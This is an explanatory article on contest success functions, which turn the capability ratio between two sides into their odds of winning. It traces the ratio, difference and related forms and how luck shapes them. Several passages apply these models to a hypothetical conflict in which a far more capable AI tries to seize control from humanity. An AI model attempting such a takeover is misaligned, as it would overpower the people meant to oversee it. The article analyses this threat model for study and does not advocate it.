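# Contest success functions and how capability ratios translate into victory odds

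## What is a contest success function?

A contest success function is a formula that gives each side's probability of winning a contest, based on what each side puts into it. Economists apply such formulas to wars, lawsuits, election campaigns, lobbying, patent races and sport. In these contests, the sides commit resources they can't recover, committing more improves their chances, and luck usually affects who wins. Researchers who study artificial intelligence have begun to use the same formulas, because whether a far more capable AI would defeat humans in a conflict depends partly on how an advantage in capability translates into a probability of winning.

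Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, define a contest as a game in which each player exerts effort to raise its probability of winning a prize. In a tournament for promotion, effort is hours of work. In a lawsuit it is mostly money, and in a war it is military capacity, which states produce from soldiers, weapons and the factories that supply them. A more neutral word is *input*, written x, which means whatever a side commits to the contest, such as troops, money, hours or computing power.

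### Probability and odds

The odds of winning are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. A side that wins two contests in three has odds of 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2 to 1. The probability of winning is the odds divided by one more than the odds, so odds of 2 to 1 give 2/3, or 67%, and odds of 99 to 1 give 99/100, or 99%.

| Odds of winning | Probability of winning | Loses one contest in |
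|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 3 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 4 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 10 |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 100 |
| 999 to 1 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

Odds describe near-certainty better than percentages do, because percentages bunch together near 100%. Raising the stronger side's chance of winning from 50% to 90% multiplies its odds by 9. Raising it from 90% to 99% adds far fewer percentage points but multiplies the odds by 11, and it cuts the weaker side's chance of survival from 10% to 1%.

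### The general form

Most contest success functions for two sides have the same skeleton:

p1 = f(x1) / (f(x1) + f(x2))

Here p1 is the first side's probability of winning, x1 and x2 are the two sides' inputs, and f is a rule that converts an input into weight in the contest. The weight is never negative and always rises with the input. Jia and colleagues call this formula the additive form. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, interprets f(x) as the impact, or merit, of what a contestant has done, so each contestant's probability of winning is its share of the total impact. If neither side commits anything, the usual convention gives each a probability of one half.

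The simplest choice is f(x) = x. In Corchón's example, two parties in an election buy advertising, and each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total. A party that buys 300 advertisements against a rival's 100 wins with probability 300/400, or 75%. If it buys 100 more, its chance rises to 400/500, or 80%. If the rival buys the extra 100 instead, the first party's chance falls to 300/500, or 60%.

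The odds explain both movements. Dividing p1 by p2 cancels the shared denominator and leaves f(x1) / f(x2), so a side's odds rise with its own input and fall with its rival's. This dependence on the rival's input distinguishes a contest from ordinary production. A factory that buys more steel makes more cars whatever its competitors do, but a party that doubles its advertising gains nothing, under f(x) = x, if the other party doubles its advertising too.

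The form extends to any number of contestants by dividing each contestant's weight by the sum of everyone's weights. This extension assumes that when a contestant drops out, the relative chances of those who remain stay the same. Corchón reports a 1996 proof by the economist Stergios Skaperdas that the additive form is equivalent to a short list of properties. Most of them are hard to object to, such as that more input helps and that contestants' names do not matter, but the assumption about dropping out is contentious.

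Corchón gives a sports league as a counterexample to the additive form. Team 1 always does better than Team 2 in their matches with each other, and Team 2 always beats Team 3. Half the time, Team 3 beats Team 1 twice, and Team 2 wins the league on points. The other half, Team 1 beats Team 3 twice and wins the league. Teams 1 and 2 therefore each have a 50% chance of the title. Without Team 3, Team 1 would win every time, but the additive form would still give each team a 50% chance. The form can therefore mislead badly when third parties weaken one rival more than another, though this problem does not arise in a contest between two sides.

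The additive form also implies that odds multiply along a chain, which helps when some opponents have never met. If A's odds against B are 3 to 1, and B's against C are 3 to 1, then A's odds against C must be 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of winning.

### Effective input and the capability ratio

Two sides seldom get the same use out of each soldier or dollar, so each side has an *effectiveness multiplier*, a, for how much each unit of its input counts. A side's *effective input* is its input times its multiplier. The *capability ratio*, R, is the stronger side's effective input divided by the weaker side's.

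Suppose 50 people compete with 200 for a contract, and each member of the smaller group does twelve times as much useful work as each member of the larger one. The smaller group has an effective input of 50 × 12 = 600 against 200, so R is 3. With f(x) = x, its odds are 3 to 1 and it wins 75% of the time, compared with 20% if both groups were equally productive per person.

Such multipliers are standard. Jia and colleagues attach one to each side and mention lawsuits and political campaigns as applications. (They multiply f(x) by a rather than multiplying x, which is equivalent when f(x) = x.) *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), a study of online contests in which workers compete for prizes, includes one called production efficiency. Intelligence is an obvious candidate for the multiplier, since a more intelligent side may get more out of the same resources, but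 it could also enter the function elsewhere.

### Where the idea came from

The formula is older than the economics of conflict. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a 1928 paper on chess by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In Zermelo's model, each player has a strength, and a player's probability of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and statisticians named it after them.

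The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959, in a book about how people choose. Batchelder (2012) explains in *Duncan Luce 1925-2012* that each available alternative has a strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total for all of them. Luce derived this "ratio rule" from an axiom about how choice probabilities change when alternatives are removed, which is the same property that the sports league violates. According to Batchelder, Luce offered the axiom as a deliberately simple theory with testable consequences, not as the correct theory of choice. If it failed a test, the failure would show which assumption needed work. Contest success functions should be treated in much the same way, as simple models to be tested.

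Jia and colleagues credit Luce, to their knowledge, with the first such functions, but Zermelo's work came 31 years earlier. They also note that Lawrence Friedman applied them to rival advertisers in 1958. Zermelo treated strength as a given trait of each player. The formula became interesting to economists once strength depended on how much a contestant chose to spend, as it does in a contest success function.

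Gordon Tullock was the economist most responsible for the change, which he came to while studying the waste that monopolies cause. In the 1950s, the usual method put this waste at about 0.1% of US gross national product. Tullock argued in a 1967 article that this estimate left out the resources that firms use up trying to become monopolists or obtain a tariff. Economists now call such spending *rent-seeking*, a term Tullock did not use, according to Econlib's short biography *Gordon Tullock*.

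In 1980 Tullock turned the idea into a game, which *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) restates clearly. (The R in the title is an exponent in Tullock's formula, not the capability ratio.) Two bidders spend money to win a political favour whose value they both know, and neither gets the money back. The higher bidder is more likely to win but isn't certain to, because the politician may have other considerations or may judge the bids imperfectly. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) presents the game as a raffle in which two people, Alan and Bob, each decide how many tickets to buy.

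In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), Jack Hirshleifer listed military combat, elections, strikes, lawsuits and even sibling rivalry as contests of the same kind. He also pointed out that Tullock's formula, in which success depends on the ratio of the two inputs, belongs to one of two natural families. In the other, success depends on the difference between the inputs.

Both families now appear in work on AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) uses Tullock's version in a model of firms whose AI systems expose them to cyberattack. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a difference version to turn the leading country's capability advantage into its probability of winning a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

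### A chance of everything or a share of it

Hirshleifer allowed two interpretations of p, and later work uses both. It can be the probability of winning the whole prize or the fraction of the prize that a side receives. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the first interpretation, with two parties fighting and the winner taking the resources of both. Corchón's account of lobbying uses the second. Farmers and taxpayers lobby for opposite extremes of a subsidy policy, and p is the point between them at which the policy settles.

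Economists can often move between the readings without harm because they tend to assume that contestants care only about the average outcome, so a 10% chance of a million dollars is worth the same as a certain $100,000. A company that bids for hundreds of contracts might well think this way. The assumption is much harder to accept when the contest happens once and the prize is control of the world. A 10% chance of keeping everything, with a 90% chance of keeping nothing, is very different for humanity from a guaranteed tenth.

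The word "takeover" suggests the first reading, but a high probability of victory for one side does not determine how much the loser keeps. Hirshleifer observed that even a conqueror who meets no resistance must use resources to find and extract the spoils, so a nation that surrenders need not expect to lose everything.

### Given inputs and chosen inputs

A contest success function takes the inputs as given and returns each side's chance of winning, for example when one side commits 300 and the other 100. It doesn't explain why the sides would commit those amounts, which is why Jia and colleagues deliberately leave costs in the background. To predict the inputs, one also needs the value of the prize and the cost of competing for it. Then one can look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side would gain by changing only its own.

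The distinction matters for any forecast that starts from capabilities. The ratio of what two sides *could* commit may be far from the ratio of what they *do* commit if the stronger side holds back or the weaker one commits everything it has.

### From an advantage in intelligence to near-certain victory

Arguments about conflict between AI and humans mostly concern the first of these matters, the step from an advantage to a win. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* distinguishes a weak AI that might simply obey, an AI of roughly human power that might make deals, and a sufficiently capable AI that might try to seize control. It defines intelligence broadly, as whatever traits go into making effective decisions, and asks whether an attempt to seize control could succeed. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that the first agent to gain a decisive cognitive and strategic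 edge could make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant. That argument depends largely on the edge being decisive, which requires the odds of winning to rise steeply enough with an advantage. How steeply they rise in real contests is an empirical question.

The size of one side's capability advantage is also hard to measure. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein lists the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities as one possible cause of war between the two sides.

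Whether a large advantage in intelligence makes victory nearly certain depends on two unknowns, the capability ratio and how quickly the odds of winning grow with it. With f(x) = x, a side with ten times its rival's effective input wins about 91% of contests, and it needs ninety-nine times as much to win 99%. If f rises more steeply, a two- or three-to-one advantage could be enough for 99%, but if it rises more slowly, even a thousandfold advantage might not be.

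## How fast do the odds grow with a capability advantage?

Economists of conflict most often use the ratio form, the formula in Tullock's 1980 game. In this form a single number, the decisiveness parameter m, sets how steeply the odds rise:

p1 = x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m)

Here x1 and x2 are effective inputs. Dividing p1 by p2 gives (x1/x2)^m, so the stronger side's odds of winning are R^m, where R is the capability ratio. A side with three times its rival's effective input has odds of 3 to 1 if m is 1, 9 to 1 if m is 2, and about 1.7 to 1 if m is 0.5.

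| Decisiveness (m) | Wins with R = 2 | Wins with R = 10 | Wins with R = 100 | R needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% | 91% | 9,801 |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 99% | 99 |
| 2 | 80% | 99% | 99.99% | about 10 |
| 4 | 94% | 99.99% | 99.999999% | about 3.2 |

Each entry in the last column, raised to the power m, gives odds of 99 to 1. Doubling m has the same effect as squaring R, so a tenfold advantage with m = 2 gives the same odds as a hundredfold advantage with m = 1. Knowing R alone therefore doesn't narrow the odds much. If an AI has ten times humanity's effective input and m is somewhere between 0.5 and 4, the AI's chance of winning could be anywhere from 76% to 99.99%.

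In the ratio form, a weaker side that commits anything has some chance of winning. When R is large, that chance is roughly 1/R^m. Cutting it to one in a million takes about a millionfold advantage if m is 1, a thousandfold advantage if m is 2, and a 32-fold advantage if m is 4.

In 1989, Hirshleifer called m the "mass effect parameter". Jia and colleagues treat it as a measure of noise, where a low m means a noisy contest. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference.

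*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* considers contests in which the winner takes everything both sides brought. It calls them "rich-rewarding" when m is above 1, because fighting then favours the richer party on average, and "poor-rewarding" when m is below 1, because fighting then favours the poorer one. Suppose a party with 300 units of resources fights one with 100. If m is 1, the richer party wins 75% of the time and ends up with 300 units on average, which is what it started with. If m is 2, it wins 90% of the time and averages 360. If m is 0.5, it averages about 254. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, concluded that one side will probably come to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low, because success makes further success more likely.

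Only the ratio of the inputs matters in this form, so 2 soldiers against 1 have the same chance of winning as 2 million against 1 million. Jia and colleagues think the form is probably popular because this property is mathematically convenient. But the property is a strong assumption about the world, and Hirshleifer's alternative drops it.

### When the gap matters instead of the ratio

The difference form is

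p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x2 − x1)))

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The first side's odds are exp(k(x1 − x2)), so they depend on the gap between the inputs, and k is the decisiveness parameter. With k = 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer used for illustration, every extra unit of lead multiplies the odds by about 1.04. A lead of 17 units roughly doubles them, and a lead of 115 gives a 99% chance of winning.

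| Inputs | First side wins, ratio form (m = 1) | First side wins, difference form (k = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 5 | 67% | 55% |
| 100 against 50 | 67% | 88% |
| 1,000 against 500 | 67% | over 99.9999% |
| 1,000 against 950 | 51% | 88% |
| 50 against 0 | 100% | 88% |

In the difference form, a 2 to 1 advantage can make almost no difference or be practically decisive, depending on the size of the conflict. This matters when both sides of a rivalry are growing. If each side doubles its effective input every year, R stays the same, and so do the odds in the ratio form. But the gap between their inputs doubles each year, which squares the leader's odds in the difference form. Odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1 after one year and 81 to 1 after two.

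The formula can also turn a tiny relative advantage into near-certain victory when armies are large. With k = 0.04, an army of 1,000,000 facing one of 999,900 has a 98% chance of winning because it has 100 more soldiers. Few people would believe this of a real war. A much smaller k would give more plausible odds for large armies, but k would then have to change with the size of the conflict, and the formula would lose most of its predictive value.

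*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) and *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2019) both use "ratio form" for every function of the type f(x1) / (f(x1) + f(x2)). That includes the difference form, where f(x) = exp(kx), so a theorem about "ratio-form" contests may cover contests in which the odds depend only on the gap between x1 and x2.

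### Hirshleifer's case for the difference form

Hirshleifer had two main complaints about how the ratio form behaves. (He also disliked its consequence that mutual peace can never be an equilibrium.)

One complaint about the ratio form is that a side that commits nothing is certain to lose, even if its opponent sends only a single soldier. This conflicts with Hirshleifer's observation that a nation that surrenders need not lose everything. In the difference form with k = 0.04, a side that commits nothing keeps a 12% chance or share against an opponent that commits 50, and 1.8% against one that commits 100.

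This is a fair objection to the ratio form, but it supports the difference form less than it seems to. Under the difference form, a passive side does well only against an opponent that has committed little. Its chance shrinks very quickly as the opponent's input grows, and is about one in 485 million against an input of 500. The ratio form is also easy to repair by adding a constant to each side's weight, a variant that Jia and colleagues mention. If each side's weight is 1 plus its input, a side that commits nothing against an input of 100 wins about 1% of the time.

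In his other complaint, Hirshleifer cited the old saying that God is on the side of the larger battalions and argued that an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. Each additional soldier should therefore raise the army's chance of winning by more than the last until the armies are equal, and by less after that. The difference form has this property for every k. With k = 0.04, an extra unit adds about one percentage point when the sides are level and less when either side is ahead.

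In the ratio form, the returns to adding force start to fall before a side matches its enemy. If m is 1 or less, each extra unit adds less to the side's chance of winning than the one before, from the very start. If m is above 1, returns rise at first, then begin to fall when the side's chance of winning reaches (m − 1)/(2m), which is always below one half. With m = 3 and an enemy force of 100, this happens at about 79 units, where the smaller side wins a third of the time.

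As evidence, Hirshleifer pointed to curves that the retired army colonel T. N. Dupuy drew from fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. The curves generally turned close to the point of equal forces, and Dupuy attributed the small displacement from that point to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit.

A small adjustment to the ratio form can't put the turning point at equality, where Hirshleifer wanted it. Ewerhart (2021) proved in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that no smooth function can have its turning point there if it depends only on the ratio, treats the two sides alike and always rewards extra input. Ewerhart notes that Alcalde and Dahm built a function with that turning point in 2007, but it isn't smooth.

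How much this matters depends on m. Against an enemy force of 100, the turning point comes at 58 if m is 2, 88 if m is 4 and 98 if m is 10. So in a very decisive contest, both forms behave much as Hirshleifer wanted. They differ more when m is low, which is also when an advantage matters least.

Hirshleifer thought the right form depended on the conflict. The ratio form should suit nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. The difference form should suit conflicts with sanctuaries and refuges, poor information, and a victor who gets tired or distracted, because a defeated side need not lose everything under those conditions.

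That advice is sensible for small conflicts but odd for large ones. Refuges and poor information ought to help the weaker side survive in both. Yet with k = 0.04, the difference form gives a side with 500 units against 1,000 practically no chance, while the ratio form with m = 1 gives it one chance in three. Someone who expects humans to survive a conflict with a much stronger AI by hiding, or because the AI's attention is elsewhere, would therefore need more than the difference form to model that.

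### Why "twice as intelligent" means nothing without a scale

The ratio and difference forms are the same formula applied to different measurements. Replacing each input in the difference form with its natural logarithm turns exp(kx) into exp(k ln x), which equals x^k, giving the ratio form with m = k. Jia and colleagues note this equivalence, and Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, explains its implications for measurement. Because nobody knows the correct unit for fighting effort in most conflicts, choosing between the forms can be understood as choosing how to convert observed quantities into effective fighting effort.

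Suppose two researchers measure an AI and a team of humans on the same set of problems. The first reports problems solved per hour, 100 for the AI and 10 for the humans. The second uses a logarithmic score that adds one point for every tenfold increase in speed, and reports 2 for the AI and 1 for the humans. The same performance makes the AI ten times as capable as the humans on the first measure and twice as capable on the second.

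If the ratio form with m = 2 is correct for problems per hour, the AI's odds are 100 to 1 and it wins 99% of the time. The second researcher can get the same answer by putting the logarithmic scores into the difference form with k = 4.6. But a third person who hears "twice as capable" and mistakenly puts R = 2 into the ratio form with m = 2 gets 80%, which gives the humans a 20% chance instead of 1%.

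We can't infer who would win from the claim that an AI is twice as intelligent as humans unless we know what scale the claim uses and how the odds depend on that scale. IQ is a poor basis for such claims because its average of 100 is a convention and a score of zero doesn't mean no intelligence. Numbers of soldiers or dollars are better because zero means none and combining two equal armies gives twice as many soldiers. But we still can't tell from these numbers whether the odds depend on the ratio between the two sides or the gap.

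Hirshleifer's point about larger battalions also depends on the scale. If one plots the chance of winning against the logarithm of a side's input, the ratio form is steepest where the sides are equal, for every value of m. The objection works only if the axis should show the number of soldiers rather than its logarithm.

Game theorists often assume that luck multiplies each side's effort, which leads to the ratio form. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun argue that in some applications it may be just as plausible to assume that luck adds to effort.

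### Between the ratio and the gap

Hwang used a simple example to show why neither the difference form nor the ratio form is satisfactory. Suppose that two fighters beat one with probability p. The difference form implies that 1,001 fighters would also beat 1,000 with probability p, since the gap is still one fighter, but one extra fighter surely matters less in a large battle. The ratio form implies that 2,000 fighters would beat 1,000 with probability p, though one could argue that a large force makes better use of a 2 to 1 advantage than a pair of fighters can.

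Hwang's integrated form allows both intuitions to be right. In terms of the natural logarithm of the odds, it is

ln(odds) = k(x1^(1−ρ) − x2^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ)

The new parameter, ρ (rho), sets where the formula lies between the other two forms. It is the difference form when ρ is 0 and approaches the ratio form, with m = k, as ρ approaches 1. The table below compares the three forms, with k (or m) chosen so that two fighters have a 67% chance of beating one in each.

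| Fighters | Difference form | Integrated form (ρ = 0.9) | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1,001 against 1,000 | 67% | just over 50% | just over 50% |
| 2,000 against 1,000 | practically 100% | 80% | 67% |
| 2 million against 1 million | practically 100% | 94% | 67% |

When ρ is 0.9, the difference from the ratio form is small enough to ignore in small contests, but at 2 million against 1 million, the weaker side's chance is 6% instead of 33%. Even a modest departure from the ratio form can therefore matter a great deal when extrapolating from small contests to enormous ones.

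ρ determines how many soldiers the stronger side must add to keep its chance of winning the same when the weaker side adds one. If the stronger side has R times as many soldiers, it must add R^ρ. With a 2 to 1 advantage, that is one soldier in the difference form, two in the ratio form, and about 1.4 if ρ is 0.5. In *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*, Hwang (2012) calls ρ the elasticity of augmentation, identifies a constant elasticity as the basic property that the ratio and difference forms share, and estimates its value from battle data instead of assuming it.

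However, Ewerhart's proof also covers the integrated form. Hirshleifer's turning point, where returns stop rising exactly at equality, therefore occurs only when ρ is 0 and the formula is simply the difference form.

### Forms in which certainty arrives, and forms in which it never does

In the ratio, difference and integrated forms, a weaker side that commits something always keeps some chance, however small. Che and Gale (2000), in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*, studied a simpler function without this feature:

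p1 = 1/2 + s(x1 − x2)

The formula applies as long as its result lies between 0 and 1. Outside that range, the side that is ahead is certain to win. Each unit of lead adds s to the probability of winning, so victory becomes certain at a lead of 1/(2s). If s is 0.01, a lead of 50 guarantees victory.

With s = 0.01, Che and Gale's piecewise-linear form has the same slope at equality as Hirshleifer's difference form with k = 0.04, and the two give nearly the same odds in close contests. A lead of 5 gives the stronger side a 55% chance of winning in both, and a lead of 20 gives 70% in the piecewise-linear form and 69% in the difference form. At a lead of 50, the piecewise-linear form gives 100% and the difference form 88%. Someone who had watched thousands of close contests might therefore be unable to tell which form was correct, and so whether a large advantage leaves the weaker side with no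 chance or a one-in-eight chance. This is a serious problem for arguments about AI, because the contests on record are mostly between humans of broadly similar ability.

With other difference functions, no advantage in resources makes victory nearly certain. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2015) analyses contests in which two sides spend money looking for evidence to put before an audience, such as a judge or an electorate. Spending raises a side's probability of finding favourable evidence, but that probability can't exceed 1, and the other side still has some chance of winning however much its rival spends. The paper connects this to voters and customers who remain loyal to one side whatever either side spends.

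The all-pay auction is the opposite extreme, in which the larger input always wins. The ratio form approaches it as m grows without limit. A side that is only 1% ahead, so that R is 1.01, wins 52% of the time if m is 10, 73% if m is 100 and 99.995% if m is 1,000. Raising k in the difference form or s in the piecewise-linear form has a similar effect, so Che and Gale's family runs from a pure lottery, where s is 0, to the all-pay auction. Many models of rivalry assume that the larger input always wins. In the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it.

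Hirshleifer placed Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, published in 1916, at this extreme. The equations describe how quickly two armies destroy each other, and the side with the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, always wins. If real wars worked like this, an AI's chance of winning would depend only on whether it was ahead, not on how far. Hwang considers Hirshleifer's interpretation potentially misleading because the equations approximate a process that involves chance. The approximation is good when the armies are large and unequal but poor when they are evenly matched, which is where the all-pay auction predicts that the slightest lead guarantees victory.

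*Contesting fake news* (2025) includes a softer version of the all-pay auction, in which the side that is ahead has fixed odds of winning, whatever the size of its lead. If those odds are 99 to 1, a side that is 1% ahead wins 99% of the time, and so does a side that is a thousand times stronger. This function would suit a contest in which the leader loses only through accidents that extra strength doesn't prevent.

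## What makes one contest more decisive than another?

A contest is decisive when luck rarely overturns an advantage. Economists model this by assuming that each side's performance depends on its effective input and on luck, and that the side that performs better wins. The contest success function then follows from how luck combines with input and how often extreme luck occurs.

Suppose each side's performance is its input plus luck, x1 + θ1 for side 1 and x2 + θ2 for side 2, where θ1 and θ2 (thetas) are independent random numbers. If side 1 has 100 units and side 2 has 60, side 2 wins only when its luck exceeds side 1's by more than 40. The same is true if the sides have 1,000 and 960 units, so when luck is additive, the odds of winning depend only on the gap between the inputs.

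The function depends on the distribution of θ, and Jia and colleagues describe two standard cases. If θ follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the result is the *probit* form, in which the stronger side's chance of winning is the share of a bell curve that lies below its lead. If θ follows an extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail toward good luck, the result is Hirshleifer's difference form, which the econometrician Daniel McFadden derived from this distribution in 1974.

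Luck can also multiply input, so that side 1's performance is x1 × θ1. The weaker side then wins only if its luck is more than R times its opponent's, so the odds depend only on the ratio. Jia's (2008) *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions* showed that the ratio form results if θ follows an inverse exponential distribution, in which the probability that θ is below z is exp(−z^(−m)). This is McFadden's model on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a product is a sum and the logarithm of an inverse exponential θ follows an extreme value distribution.

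These derivations show how much luck a given value of m or k implies. In the difference form with k = 0.04, the standard deviation of each side's luck is about 32 units of input. In the ratio form, one standard deviation of luck (on a logarithmic scale) multiplies or divides a side's performance by 3.6 if m is 1, by 1.9 if m is 2 and by 1.4 if m is 4. The value of m therefore implies how much an army's performance would vary if it fought the same battle repeatedly with the same forces. Only luck that differs between the sides affects who wins, so a storm that halves both armies' performance doesn't change the outcome.

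### Lucky underdogs and unlucky favourites

The same odds can come from very different kinds of upset. In 1992, Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley had already derived the ratio form with m = 1 from exponential luck, in which huge values are very rare but values near zero are fairly common. For two sides, this gives exactly the same odds as Jia's inverse exponential luck with m = 1.

If R is 100, the weaker side wins one contest in 101, whether luck is exponential or inverse exponential. With exponential luck, it wins because the stronger side fails. In these upsets, the stronger side performs on average at about 1% of its usual level, while the weaker side performs at about twice its own. With inverse exponential luck, the weaker side wins because its luck is typically about a hundred times its usual level.

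A record of wins and losses doesn't show whether an upset happened because the stronger side blundered or because the weaker side stumbled on something extraordinary, but the difference matters for AI. A very capable AI might prevent most of its own blunders, and so most upsets of the first kind, by checking its plans carefully. It would have less control over the second kind.

### Why the tails matter most in a mismatch

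When one side is far ahead, the other can win only through extreme luck, so its odds depend on the tails of the luck distribution. The table below compares four assumptions about *net luck*, the weaker side's luck minus the stronger side's. A lead of 1 is defined as the lead that gives the stronger side a 75% chance of winning, so all four assumptions give the same odds at that point. In the bounded case, net luck is equally likely to take any value between −2 and 2. The heavy-tailed case uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink very slowly.

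| Lead | Bounded | Normal (probit form) | Extreme value (difference form) | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | never | 1 in 11 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 7 |
| 5 | never | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 244 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 | never | 1 in 130 billion | 1 in 59,050 | 1 in 32 |

*The weaker side's chance of winning*

The same comparison works when luck multiplies input, if each unit of lead stands for a tripling of R. All four assumptions then give a side with a threefold advantage a 75% chance of winning. When the advantage is a thousandfold, the weaker side's chance is zero if luck is bounded, 1 in 90,000 if its logarithm is normal, 1 in 1,000 in the ratio form and 1 in 20 if it is heavy-tailed. As with Che and Gale's form, the odds in close contests are a poor guide to the odds in mismatches.

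Data from past contests have not settled even the choice between the table's normal and extreme value columns. Jia and colleagues recount that a 1965 comparison found the probit form considerably better on three data sets, while a 1966 comparison found the difference form better on all six of its data sets. Batchelder concluded in a 1983 survey that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data. So much is needed because the two columns barely differ until the lead is large, when upsets are too rare to count easily.

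The obstacle is a lack of data on mismatches. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) studies contests with a vast number of entrants, such as competitions for research grants. It proves that if luck adds to effort, one can work out the whole distribution of luck, apart from a constant, from the chances of winning. But this requires knowing those chances at every level of effort, including levels at which almost nobody wins.

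Without such data, we have to reason about where the luck comes from. If luck is the sum of many small, independent accidents, its distribution will be close to normal, and a large lead will be very safe. Heavy tails are more plausible when a single event can outweigh everything else. For example, an AI that could lose only if thousands of small things went wrong together would almost never lose, but one with a single undiscovered flaw might remain vulnerable however far ahead it was, unless its extra capability also helped it find the flaw.

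### When the best idea wins

In a research contest, luck comes from not knowing which idea will work. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) builds on *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) to show that Tullock's contest can describe a search for the best idea.

Suppose two firms compete to design a product. One runs 300 experiments and the other runs 100. Each experiment produces a design of random quality, drawn from the same distribution for both firms, and the firm with the best design wins. Each of the 400 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins with probability 300/400, or 75%. Its odds of winning are 3 to 1, the same as the ratio of experiments, which is the ratio form with m = 1.

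This result doesn't depend on the distribution of quality, as long as ties are negligible. Even if one design in a million is vastly better than the rest, the firm with three times as many draws is three times as likely to find it. A side with ten times as many researchers, all equally productive, would lose the race for the best idea one time in eleven. Programs that play the board game Hex show a similar pattern when one has more computing power than the other.

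Baye and Hoppe also covered patent races, in which the first firm to succeed wins. If one firm is three times as likely as its rival to succeed on any given day, its odds of finishing first are 3 to 1. Spending improves those odds by raising the firm's daily chance of success. If doubling spending less than doubles that chance, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, m is below 1.

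The search account also helps explain Jia's inverse exponential luck. In that model, doubling a side's input has exactly the same effect as giving it 2^m times as many attempts and counting only the best, which means four times as many attempts when m = 2. *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests* (Fu and Lu, 2008) extended the link between noisy performance and the ratio form to contests that rank everyone and award several prizes.

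A contest is much more decisive when the result depends on the total of many random draws rather than the best single draw. Suppose one side has 110 draws and the other has 100, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the best draw wins, the larger side has a 52% chance of winning. If the higher total wins, its chance is about 88%, because each side's good and bad draws largely cancel out. Repeated rounds can average out luck in much the same way. By this reasoning, a contest that depends on a single breakthrough should be much less decisive than one that depends on the combined output of thousands of factories.

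The weak point in applying this to AI is the assumption that both sides draw ideas from the same distribution. If one side's worst idea were better than the other's best, the first side would need only one draw to win.

### Persuading a judge

Noise can also be what the contestants don't know. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Skaperdas and Vaidya in which a plaintiff and a defendant present evidence to a judge. The judge starts with some odds that the defendant is guilty and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

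new odds = starting odds × (plaintiff's evidence / defendant's evidence)^m

The model uses a power of the ratio because, in experiments, people's perception of brightness and loudness follows a power law. If the judge starts at odds of 1 to 1, the exponent m is 1 and the plaintiff's evidence is three times as strong, the new odds are 3 to 1, which is a belief of 75%. A judge who convicted at random with that probability would convict 75% of the time, as the ratio form predicts. A starting bias towards one side works like an effectiveness multiplier.

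Judges aren't supposed to decide at random. Suppose a judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt passes a threshold. If both sides know the threshold and the judge's starting odds of guilt, the contest becomes an all-pay auction with a handicap. If they don't know the starting odds, their chances of winning can follow the ratio form instead. The evidence and the judge's reasoning are the same in both cases, so the difference in decisiveness exists only from the contestants' point of view.

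In the persuasion contests of Skaperdas and colleagues, each side either finds one piece of favourable evidence or finds nothing. Suppose a side has a 50% chance of winning if both sides or neither find evidence, and a 90% chance if it alone finds some. If the weaker side finds evidence half the time, the stronger side's chance of winning can't exceed 70%, however much it spends. Even if it spends enough to find evidence almost every time, it wins about 50% of the cases in which the weaker side also finds some, and about 90% of the rest.

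Corchón and Dahm (2010), in *Foundations for contest success functions*, considered a decision-maker whose bias is unknown to the contestants and equally likely to take any value within a fixed range. If the bias adds to each side's merit, Che and Gale's piecewise-linear form results, and a large enough lead guarantees victory. If the bias multiplies merit, the ratio form with m = 1 can result, and the weaker side still has a chance because an extreme bias reduces the stronger side's merit almost to zero.

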